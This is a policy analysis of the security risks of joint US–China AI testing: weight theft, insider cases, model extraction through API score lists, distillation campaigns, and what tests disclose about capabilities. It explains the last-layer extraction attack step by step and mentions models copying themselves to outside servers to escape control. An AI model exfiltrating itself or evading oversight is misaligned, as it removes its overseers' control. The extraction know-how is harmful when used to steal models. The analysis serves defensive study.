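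RAND also named seven measures that developers should take first, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. None was in wide use in 2024, though RAND thought companies could introduce all seven within a year. It judged SL5 impossible to reach at the time. Its experts largely agreed on the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states.

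Later accounts suggest slow progress. Arnold (2025) argued in the commentary *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that American laboratories remained critically vulnerable to theft and that secure data centres take years to build. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told a congressional commission that the developers were relative newcomers with little experience of sophisticated spying. Lohn (2026) added in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* that the new laws in California and New York set only generic cybersecurity requirements.

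The most specific recent claim is from 4 December, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The report relies on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. If it is true, both companies are at least one level below what RAND thought a developer needs against a leading state's ordinary operations, and at least two below what it needs against that state's top-priority operations.

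The companies are trying to catch up. OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, according to a source cited in The Indian Express, and *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies have been recruiting from American intelligence agencies. Specialists are still writing the requirements for the highest security level, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is only a first revision. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a design that companies could build with proven technology, but its restricted connections and fixed software make it unsuitable for most commercial use.

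Weak defences undercut part of the objection to foreign testers. If Chinese hackers can already get past an SL3 company's security, they have little need to pose as testers, and excluding testers protects very little. If developers reach SL4, however, other routes will narrow, and a tester's access to the building will be more useful to a spy. Better security therefore gives hosts a reason to be stricter about visits, even as it makes remote testing safer.

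Supervised testing might also remove one reason to steal a model's weights. Lohn pointed out that Anthropic had not made its Mythos model available for others to try, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. Supervised queries would give Beijing another way to find out. Beijing would still want the model for its own use, though, and the host would be giving away information about the model's abilities.

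### How thieves have taken AI secrets

The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google. Prosecutors said he began copying confidential files to a personal cloud account in May 2022 and continued for about a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Published accounts of the case do not mention model weights. Ding had authorized access to the files as an employee. While still at Google, he founded an AI company in China, and prosecutors alleged that he had an intern use his badge to make it look as if he was in the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

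In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026) quoted an FBI official who called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, and the judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison.

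Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to him, Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The case is good evidence that an employee can steal AI secrets, but much weaker evidence that the Chinese government sent him.

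In another insider case, still unproven, the Justice Department announced on 13 October the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing described regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted him for a new AI venture. His lawyer said that the charge concerns only a law on recording, and that prosecutors have not accused Alfozan of stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state.

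Outsiders have also broken into AI companies' systems. In 2023 a hacker took details about GPT-4 from OpenAI's internal message channels. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the company's main store of code, which OpenAI says does not contain the weights. In October another security firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had got into Anthropic channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records. A spy agency would presumably get at least as far as these small firms and keep it secret.

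Lohn listed the routes China has used to acquire AI technology: recruiting researchers, smuggling chips, and training models on the answers of American models. He also cited Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign that took intellectual property from large American technology companies in 2009. The thieves and suspects in these cases were employees, hackers, smugglers or customers, and none of the cases involved a government testing arrangement.

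That record is weaker evidence than it looks. There has been no public American–Chinese test at level C or above, so Chinese testers have had no opportunity to steal anything. British testers have queried unreleased American models since 2024 with no publicly reported theft, but the two countries are allies. RAND also warned that sophisticated hackers usually go undetected for years, and several of its experts said most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public.

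Leaks of weights are a closer precedent. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which a leading model leaked and could not be recalled. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024 the head of Mistral, a French developer, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. The developers had given the weights to outsiders they trusted, so nobody had to break in. Terms of use did not keep the weights private among researchers and customers, so a host has little reason to rely on a similar promise from a rival state.

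## Could testers copy a model by questioning it?

A tester without access to a model's weights still collects its answers, which a rival developer can use in two ways. Model extraction means working out some of the model's parameters or design details from the answers. In distillation, the developer trains a second model on them until it picks up some of the same abilities. Extraction gives exact knowledge of a small part of the original, while distillation reveals none of its weights. Distillation is still the bigger worry for the host of a joint test, and American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing it on a huge scale.

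### Recovering parameters from answers

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, by sending less than $20 worth of queries through the company's ordinary customer interface.

The attack exploits a language model's last layer. The earlier layers turn the text into a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width, often a few thousand. The last layer multiplies that list by a grid of weights, W, to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. Because each long list of scores is computed from only h numbers, an attacker who collects the score lists for many different prompts will find that, after the first h lists, every new one is a weighted sum of the earlier ones. Counting the lists up to that point gives the width. A standard matrix calculation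 on the same lists then gives W multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix, which the attacker can't remove.

Companies did not give customers full score lists, but OpenAI and Google showed them the scores of the few most likely tokens and let them push chosen tokens up the ranking. The researchers used both features to read the full list a few tokens at a time. They found widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, and spent $200 and $800 to find the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed those last two widths and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that extracting the whole last layer would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, and chose not to do it.

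The last layer is a very small part of a large model. Meta's LLaMA 65B has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its last layer holds about 262 million of its 65 billion parameters, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layer before it, because the calculations between layers are not simple multiplications. Older methods that recover entire networks work only on small ones of a different type. The researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer, though the width is a clue to the model's total size, which companies usually keep secret.

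Before the paper came out, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the paper suggested is to stop customers from using the two features in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The attack is now dated, and the Chinese campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026 targeted answers and reasoning rather than parameters.

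The episode still matters for anyone who builds a special interface for foreign testers. An interface that returned the full score list would make the attack far easier than it was in 2024, since a few thousand lists would reveal the model's width. The host can show only the top few scores and leave out the feature that raises the scores of chosen tokens, which all the attacks on commercial interfaces needed. These limits make the test slightly less informative, because full scores show how close a model came to an answer it did not give, which helps testers look for rare behaviour.

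### How answers become training data

Distillation is a common technique, and developers use it on their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. The stronger model is the teacher and the other is the student. The usual steps are these:

1. The developer collects questions. They may come from public databases or from conversations between the developer's existing model and its customers.
2. It sends each question to the teacher, usually with an instruction to write out the reasoning, and saves the question, reasoning and answer as one text.
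3. It discards wrong or poor answers and tidies the rest, often with another model as the marker.
4. It trains the student on these texts, so that the student learns to predict the teacher's tokens.

In another version, the student attempts the problems itself and the teacher marks the attempts. The training program then adjusts the student to produce more answers like those that got high marks.

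NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes an early example. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

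A student model can learn much more from full reasoning traces than from short answers. Suppose the answer to a hard mathematics question is 113. If the saved text has only the answer, the student gets one or two tokens to imitate and learns little except that this question goes with this number. A trace of 3,000 tokens also shows what the teacher model tried first, where it noticed a mistake and how it checked the result. The student learns from every token, and the methods it picks up can carry over to other questions.

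Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the harvested exchanges contain little about either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based this on its own research but did not publish the experiment, and it has a commercial interest in the subject. The finding is still plausible because general reasoning helps with nearly every task. If it's right, a test made up only of harmless mathematics would still give testers something useful for copying the model.

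Answers without refusals are also valuable because a refusal contains no method, and a student model trained on refusals learns to refuse. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai outside China) tried to collect hacking solutions from Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to models whose safeguards they considered weaker.

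### The campaigns of 2026

OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models in 2025, after DeepSeek's cheap R1 model became famous, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). A rival company, Anthropic, published the first detailed numbers in February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers to train competing models on it without permission.

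A larger accusation followed in June. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, made through more than 25,000 accounts, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. By September, Anthropic's count for Alibaba had grown to 151 million for May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. The two periods overlap, so adding the counts could count some exchanges twice.

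| Company | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September disclosure | Accounts in the September disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May–July) | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million (May–July) | 5,380 in one network |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) | No number |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No number | No number |
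| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) | More than 1,500 |

Nearly all of Anthropic's exchange counts are minimums, but they overstate how much training material the companies got. Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its replies as their models' work, and that Moonshot kept at least some of those exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic also said that SenseTime had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

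American officials made their own accusations in July, saying that Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 model from Fable 5, and Bessent warned of possible sanctions, according to CTV News. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), published in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

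### How strong the accusations are

Anthropic's best-supported claim is that many false accounts sent Claude a great deal of suspicious traffic, since it can count that in its own logs. Linking the traffic to particular companies takes more inference. Anthropic said it matched internet addresses and request data, in some cases traced accounts to individual researchers or senior staff, and sometimes had confirmation from other companies that saw the same activity. It expressed high confidence in these links, but outsiders can't check this because the logs are private.

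The claim that the answers were used to train particular models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 to 3.7, depends even more on what Anthropic says it saw. Anthropic also has reasons to make the charge, since it supports limits on chip sales to China, and CTV News reported that it and OpenAI had lobbied Washington against cheap Chinese models.

The government's advisory has at least one error. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. This may be careless drafting and doesn't refute the rest, but it is a reason not to treat the advisory as independent proof of each detail. The agencies' account of Moonshot also differs in emphasis from Anthropic's. The agencies stressed Fable 5, while Anthropic's published account mainly describes traffic to its Opus models.

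Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the accusers. The papers in the Reuters review openly describe training on OpenAI's output, including an April 2025 paper by Alibaba researchers who used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in several languages. These acknowledged uses were much smaller than the alleged campaigns. They show that the method was routine, but not who was behind the false accounts.

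China's foreign ministry rejected the accusations, as Stan reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The commerce ministry called the charges groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). But its spokesperson defended distillation as a common and neutral technique, and said that American companies had distilled many Chinese models. That is closer to saying the practice is legitimate than to denying that it happened. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusation, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and Moonshot did not respond to Reuters in July.

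Accounts also differ on how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said that it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side published a measurement. The answer matters for joint testing because it affects how much a country could gain from the model outputs its testers bring home.

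### How a joint test compares

A joint test with 2,000 tasks, each run ten times, would produce 20,000 transcripts. Alibaba's operators allegedly collected 7,550 times as many exchanges. At the peak rate Anthropic reported, they would have collected 20,000 in about ten minutes. Even Xiaomi's count, the smallest in the September disclosure, is 20 times the size of the test.

This comparison somewhat understates the size of the test, because one transcript can contain many exchanges. In a hacking test the model runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, and each of those steps is an exchange. With 50 steps per attempt, the 20,000 transcripts contain a million exchanges. That is less than 1% of Alibaba's total but two and a half times Xiaomi's.

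The bigger problem with the comparison is that a small set of good examples can be enough to improve a model. Researchers made s1, a 2025 model, by training an existing open model on only about a thousand well-chosen worked solutions, which made it better at hard mathematics. Anthropic also found that distillation could significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had used, though it didn't say how many fewer. If the tested model solves half of the 2,000 tasks, the tester will have worked solutions to a thousand different problems, about as many as s1 was trained on.

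The student model in s1 already knew a lot of mathematics, and the examples mostly taught it to use that knowledge in longer chains of reasoning. A thousand examples would do much less for a model that lacked the underlying knowledge, such as how a particular industrial control system works. The s1 examples were also carefully selected, whereas many test tasks are too easy or too similar to teach much. But in a joint test, the testers may write the tasks themselves and could choose them with training in mind.

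Real tests have been smaller than this example. The American institute gave o1 40 hacking challenges and the British institute gave it 47, so even a perfect score would have produced fewer than a hundred solved problems, far short of the thousand used to train s1. The risk of copying grows if testers add questions from many fields, as a thorough test of an unknown model would require.

### Answers that no customer can buy

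The comparison with the campaigns strongly suggests that testing at level C, where the tester queries a model already on sale, adds little risk of copying. A rival that can get millions of the same kind of answer elsewhere gains almost nothing from 20,000 more.

Level D is different because the tester may get an unreleased model, a model that does not refuse, or a model's full reasoning, none of which a customer can buy. Anthropic reported that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. All the campaigns it disrupted in that period targeted models on general sale. So the evidence that a rival can get plenty of answers without a test doesn't apply to the models a level D test would make available.

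Zhipu's hacking campaign shows how close testing a model can be to copying it. Anthropic said Zhipu's researchers turned public lists of software flaws into hacking challenges and collected a leading American model's attempts to solve them. Safety institutes use the same kind of challenge. A level D test would provide the solutions that Zhipu apparently wanted, without the safeguards that made Zhipu give up on Fable. A thousand such solutions might well be worth more to a rival than a million ordinary customer exchanges, but that is a guess, since the published counts measure only volume.

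The host can reduce the risk of copying by choosing which model to share and which safeguards to switch off. Testers checking whether the safeguards work should get the model with them on. Testers measuring what the model could do without safeguards need the riskier version, but perhaps only for one subject and a few dozen tasks.

### What limits cost the test

Copying should be easier to detect in joint testing than among a company's ordinary customers. Anthropic has to guess who is behind a false account, while the host of a test can give each tester a named account and log every query. The organisers could then spot queries more useful for training a model than for testing one, such as thousands of requests to rewrite or grade text.

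However, logging would let the host's developer train its next model on the testers' questions. Testers who don't want to reveal what their government knows might also hold back their most sensitive questions, which would leave gaps in the areas where a dangerous ability matters most.

Query quotas limit how much a tester can take, but their effect depends on whether they restrict the number of tasks or the number of attempts at each. Distillers want many different problems, and they learn much less from ten attempts at one problem than from single attempts at ten. Testers need repeated attempts to detect abilities that a model shows only occasionally. If a model solves a task on 5% of attempts, one try will reveal that ability 5% of the time and ten tries will reveal it 40% of the time. A host worried about distillation therefore does less damage to the test by cutting the number of tasks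 than by cutting the attempts at each. Having fewer tasks still makes the score less precise. For a model that solves about half the tasks, cutting them from 2,000 to 200 raises the margin of error from roughly 2 percentage points to 7, which is enough to hide a modest improvement over an older model.

A tight quota also makes elicitation harder. If the queries testers use to find good prompts and tools count against the limit, the testers may report a strong model as weak. The organisers could let them prepare on a model that is already on sale, though the best prompts for an old model are not always the best for a new one.

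Withholding reasoning traces removes the most valuable training material. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning, because summaries are less useful for training. Hiding the traces does not protect them completely. Anthropic said that one unnamed lab had tested more than 12,000 different requests to get at them and a few had worked. In a joint test, a log and a quota would make that many attempts hard to miss.

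But the reasoning traces can show testers whether a model failed because it didn't know how to do something or because it chose not to try, and whether it recognised that it was being tested. Testers who see only the final answers have to take the host's word on both. The organisers could let testers read the traces on the host's machines and take home only scores and short notes. However, reading is slow, and testers who later suspect a mistake can't go back to the text without the host's permission. The host could also run a program on its own machines to grade the traces, if the testers can inspect the program first.

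Some of the defences that companies now use against distillers would undermine a joint test. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts about a few valuable abilities, and safety tests produce the same pattern. A foreign tester using an ordinary customer account could easily be flagged and lose access halfway through. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies to subtly alter a model's answers when they suspect distillation. If a host did this to testers, they would be measuring a worse model than the real one. The host would have to promise not to, and a rival's testers would have no easy way to check. They could compare the answers with those from a customer account, but only if the model is on sale, and the company might be altering those answers too.

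Contract terms are the limit that would disrupt testing least. An agreement could forbid training on the transcripts, specify who may hold them, and set a date for deleting them. The test would hardly change, except that testers who wanted to use the answers to train an automatic marker would need an exemption. Terms did not stop the campaigns, which Anthropic says broke its rules from the start, and there is no obvious court to enforce them between governments. Still, a named institute that breaks a written rule loses its access and embarrasses its government, so it has more at stake than the owner of a false account.

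The two governments have some basis for writing such a rule. When US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended the technique but said it was open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official quoted in the Reuters review. Chinese developers have also asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins. A testing agreement would have to answer the same question, but only for a short list of named people and one set of transcripts.

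Choosing testers who do not build models would also help. Staff at BAAI, which develops large models, could use the transcripts directly, whereas staff at CAICT would have to pass them to someone else. This choice would not stop a determined government, but it would make quiet reuse by colleagues less likely. However, people who build models are often the best at getting good performance out of them, so a host that excludes them may get a weaker test.

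## What tests reveal about both sides

Testers learn how good the host's model is even if they never train a model on the answers they collect. Finding out what a rival's models can and cannot do is called capability mapping. It differs from technology transfer because the testers' side learns about a model without gaining any new ability. If Chinese testers find that an American model solves 60% of a set of hacking problems, Chinese models will be no better at hacking, but the Chinese government will have a better idea of what attacks to expect.

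Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, distinguished the two dangers. "Proliferation" is the spread of information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use abilities (dual-use means useful for both civilian and military purposes). "Unintended capabilities disclosure" is the spread, against the government's wishes, of information about how strong a country's or developer's offensive or dual-use abilities are. Track IIs are unofficial meetings between private citizens, so Guest and Williams were thinking of conversations rather than tests.

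Testing also risks both proliferation and disclosure, which need different precautions. A log of ten thousand answers can cause proliferation because a developer can train on it, while a table of scores causes only disclosure. A host that lets testers take home only scores therefore prevents most of the proliferation but very little of the disclosure.

The official tasks of CAISI, a U.S. government body, already include assessing "the capabilities of U.S. and adversary AI systems" and the state of international AI competition. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V3.1 found that the best American model beat the Chinese one on almost every set of problems, by the widest margin in software engineering and hacking. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. A Chinese developer that let CAISI's staff into a joint test would have to assume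 that they were also using it to assess Chinese capabilities.

### What the host gives away

| What the rival learns | What it could do with it | When it goes stale |
|---|---|---|
| The model's level on hacking, biology or military tasks | Change its spending on defences and weapons | Within months, though the rate of progress stays useful longer |
| Tasks the model fails | Attack systems in which the host uses the model | When the developer replaces the model, unless the new one has the same fault |
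| Weak points in the safeguards | Get dangerous help from the model at once | Within days, if the developer hears of them |
| The gap between the public and internal versions | Decide whether the internal model is worth stealing | When the developer releases the internal version |

It is hard to act quickly on a single measurement of a country's AI capability. Guest and Williams gave the example of a country whose superiority in AI-enabled cyber defence becomes well known. Its rivals might invest in more sophisticated attacks, or look for ways to compete that don't involve hacking. Such decisions take years to produce results, and test scores go out of date much sooner. Moonshot's Kimi K3 fell from third in a global ranking of models in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because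 other companies had released better models. A rival that repeated the same test every few months would learn how fast the host was improving, which is more useful for planning than any single score.

A single score can also be very imprecise. CAISI based its preliminary estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on one set of 41 exploit development tasks (turning a software flaw into a working attack). It warned that the estimate was less certain than those for other models. If a model solves about half of 41 tasks, the margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points either way.

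Scores on military tasks are harder still to interpret. A general model might do well at planning supply routes, but an army would add its own data and software before relying on it, and the testers would see neither. Guest and Williams thought information about military abilities could do harm by removing doubt, since a state that is unsure what its rival can do may hold back from bolder hostile action.

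Test failures matter most if the rival knows where the host uses the model. Guest and Williams gave the example of a country revealing that the AI systems in its critical infrastructure are not robust, which shows its rivals where to attack. A developer can train a fault out of the next model, but if that model is trained on similar data, it may well have the same fault.

Of the weaknesses that tests reveal, weak safeguards are the easiest to exploit. In its assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the safeguards let the model help develop hacking tools and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of comparable American models. Anyone who read the assessment could have exploited these gaps the same day. However, the model seemed more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

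Such a finding stays useful longer if the tester doesn't report it. OpenAI quickly fixed the flaws that CAISI reported in ChatGPT Agent, but a flaw that a rival keeps secret remains until someone else finds it. Findings about a model with published weights are less useful, because people who run their own copy can get around the safeguards anyway.

The gap between public and internal versions is the hardest item for a rival to estimate from outside. CAISI's eight-month figure is based only on publicly released models. A tester at level D would also learn how much further the company had got in private. By comparing the model with and without safeguards, the tester could judge how much dangerous ability the filters were blocking, and so whether getting past them was worth the effort.

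### What the tester gives away

The host of a remote test can read every question. Guest and Williams noticed that people can draw inferences about AI capabilities from conversation alone. If someone mentions that a developer has started testing for a particular dangerous ability, listeners may conclude that its models could plausibly have it. If participants mostly describe disasters that start with cyberattacks, listeners may decide, rightly or wrongly, that the speakers have seen evidence of better hacking models. A list of test questions allows the same inferences in far more detail.

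Suppose Chinese testers send an American model 400 hacking questions, 250 about one make of industrial controller and ten about banks. The host would reasonably guess that Chinese factories or utilities depend on that controller, and that someone in Beijing thinks it is vulnerable. Questions about weapons can also reveal what the tester's government knows, because testers have to know that a production problem exists before they can ask about it.

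The testers can limit what they reveal by keeping the answer key at home, so that the host sees the questions but not which answers the testers count as correct. This protection is partial because skilled testers follow up. If a tester accepts one answer and spends an hour pressing the model on another, the host can guess which was right. At level B, the testers usually have to send the key with the questions, or the host has to send the answers back for marking.

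Testers could also add decoy questions on subjects that don't worry them, but these use up the query quota, and a host with a long enough log may learn to spot them. Testers may leave out a subject because they know nothing about it or because they know too much, so omissions are less informative than one might expect.

### Nuclear and biological tests

These leaks are hardest to avoid when the subject is nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and colleagues listed tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities among the areas of safety work that involve sensitive national security information. The most useful test questions are also the most sensitive. A model that can recite a physics textbook adds little to the danger, since anyone can buy the textbook. To find out whether a model could help build a weapon, testers have to ask about the steps the textbook leaves out,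 and they need to know the right answers to mark the model's.

The law makes this worse when the tests cover nuclear weapons. American law treats information about their design as secret, whoever produced it, unless the government has declassified it. An American tester therefore could not put the best questions to a Chinese model running on Chinese servers, or report the results freely, because telling the host that its model had answered such a question correctly would confirm a secret. China already has nuclear weapons, so the harm would probably come from revealing details of modern American designs, or from the risk that the information would spread further.

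Governments keep less of biology secret, and much of the dangerous knowledge is in published papers. Specialists also know which published steps fail in practice and how to fix them, and good test questions depend on that knowledge. Such questions can raise suspicion. The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but allows research on defences. If a tester asks why a pathogen stops working at a particular stage of production, the host may wonder how the tester's government learned this.

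Hacking tests are more flexible because testers can build problems around flaws that software companies have already published and fixed. But a strong model may discover a new flaw in real software during the test. The tester sees it in the answer and the host sees it in the log, so two rival governments may know of an unfixed flaw in a product that both countries use. An agreement on hacking tests would need a rule on who tells the manufacturer and how soon.

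### Elicitation methods

Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, can show the host how to make its model more capable. Suppose American testers connect a Chinese model to a program they wrote, which lets the model keep notes, run a debugger and go back a step when an attack fails. The model solves 45% of the hacking problems with the program and 20% without it. The host has a log of every message the program sent, and competent engineers could use it to build something similar. The host's model would then be better at hacking in ordinary use too. If the program runs on the host's machines, the host can copy it.

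Testers could withhold their best tools, but they would then measure 20% and report a dangerous model as mediocre. With a Chinese model whose weights are public, they can avoid this choice by running the test on their own computers, where no host is watching. They can't do this with a closed model.

Guest and Williams divided safety tests into two kinds. Tests for offensive abilities measure things like knowledge of how to build bioweapons. Tests for evasive abilities measure whether a model could escape human control, for example by copying itself to a server outside the developer's reach. Either kind may require the tester to improve the ability being measured. A rival could use a better hacking model against the country that helped improve it, but it is hard to see how a rival could aim a model that escapes everybody's control at one country. Guest and Williams therefore judged methods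 for evasive tests safer to share than those for offensive tests.

A government may not want to share a good test of offensive AI abilities, even one without elicitation tricks. Guest and Williams noted that a rival that can't measure its own offensive abilities will find it harder to plan to use them. But the rival could also release a dangerous model by mistake for the same reason. Guest and Williams accepted that sharing such tests might be worthwhile if the rival were likely to have an accident and unlikely to attack. They did not assess whether China is such a rival.

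Sharing evasive tests carries some risk. Guest and Williams cited work by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, on whether a model could replicate itself. They thought such methods might help anyone trying to build better AI agents. Another risk is that some lessons about testing apply only to models above a certain level of capability, so a government that shares them implies that it has such a model.

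A method needs less protection as it becomes widely known. Nobody needs to protect the prompt "think step by step" any more, for example. The methods worth guarding are those that a government's testers have developed but not published, because a host could not learn them from papers.

### Topics that rivals can discuss safely

Most of the topics that Guest and Williams considered low-risk are ones that participants can discuss without any private information about their own models:

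- what developers should do to reduce risk, such as inviting outside audits before release
- how different countries regulate AI, and what they have learned from it
- which risks need international action, and which "red lines" nobody should cross
- how to keep dangerous AI from spreading to third countries
- how accidents or misuse could lead to catastrophe
- technical safety methods that don't make models much more useful, such as detecting when a system behaves abnormally
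- rules for safety tests, and the technical details of tests for evasive abilities

A topic that is safe to discuss in general terms can become risky once someone gets specific. Explaining how a company checks its models for misuse could reveal their design or training data, and describing in detail how it guards its weights would help a thief. Guest and Williams admitted that several of these discussions would be more productive with private information. They left out the risk that spies might approach people who attend.

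The list only partly matches the official talks. According to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the talks cover hacking, bioweapons, out-of-control AI agents, military use and mass surveillance. Of these, only out-of-control agents clearly call for evasive tests. For hacking and bioweapons, officials could safely compare rules and procedures, such as how long before release a company should test, but would have to be much more careful about the tests themselves.

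### Two tests compared

How much a joint test reveals depends heavily on its subject. In a test for false or biased answers, American and Chinese testers might write 500 questions in English and Chinese about medicine, history and job applications, and put them to each other's public models. The testers want to know what ordinary users get, so they ask as ordinary users would and reveal no special techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. They also don't need access to an unreleased model or one without safeguards.

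The host would learn which errors the other government cares about, but most of that is already public. The testers would learn, for example, that the model gives wrong drug doses more often in one language than in another, which any customer could find out. Each side also has something to offer, because testing a model in many languages takes linguistic and cultural knowledge that one country may lack. The governments would be more likely to quarrel over what counts as false than over spying. China requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and an American tester might mark down an answer for upholding them.

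A test of attacks on power-grid software is very different, though both governments have good reason to want one. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, said it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. Suppose American testers want to know whether an unreleased Chinese model, without its safeguards, could help someone black out a city. They build a mock control network, including the software that opens and closes circuit breakers, and let the model try to take it over.

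To make the test realistic, the Americans have to copy the products their own grid uses, the way engineers connect to them and the defences in place. Bucknall and colleagues warned that estimating the risk AI hacking poses to a country's infrastructure may take in-depth knowledge of that infrastructure, which few governments would want to show a rival. The Chinese company's log would record these details of the American grid. If the model succeeded, the log would also contain a working plan, made with American testers' help, for attacking an American-style grid.

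China would also reveal a lot. The testers would learn how well an unreleased Chinese model hacks, which routes it tries first and what traces it leaves, and American utilities could set their alarms to detect those traces. But the information the Americans reveal would probably stay useful for longer, because utilities often keep control equipment for more than a decade, while the Chinese company may replace its model within a year.

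The testers could protect themselves by simulating a grid unlike any real one, but the result would be weak evidence of whether a real grid would hold. Each side could also test its own models on its own mock grid. That would miss the case that worries Washington most, a Chinese model attacking the American grid. The Americans can test that case alone only if the Chinese developer publishes the model's weights.

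### Choosing what to disclose

A supporter of joint testing could object that much of this disclosure is the purpose of the test. Rivals want to test together partly because they don't believe each other's claims, and a test from which neither learned anything would not change that. Guest and Williams acknowledged that governments sometimes reveal what they can do on purpose, as part of arms control, and that this has in some cases made relations more stable, for instance by reducing the fear of a surprise attack. They therefore counted only *unintended* disclosure as a problem.

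A state wants to choose what it discloses, and a test takes some of that choice away. Washington might be glad to show Beijing that an American model refuses to help with pathogens, but much less glad to show how well it hacks. It is hard to test one ability without revealing others. A model that tries to copy itself to another server has to break in somewhere, so even a test for evasive abilities, the kind that Guest and Williams thought safer to share, shows the testers a good deal about how well it hacks.

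The host could insist on choosing every question, but the rival would then suspect the host of leaving out awkward ones. The two sides could compromise by agreeing in advance on the subjects, the number of tasks and the form of the report, and letting the testers write the questions. The host would then know roughly what it will disclose, but some answers may still surprise it.

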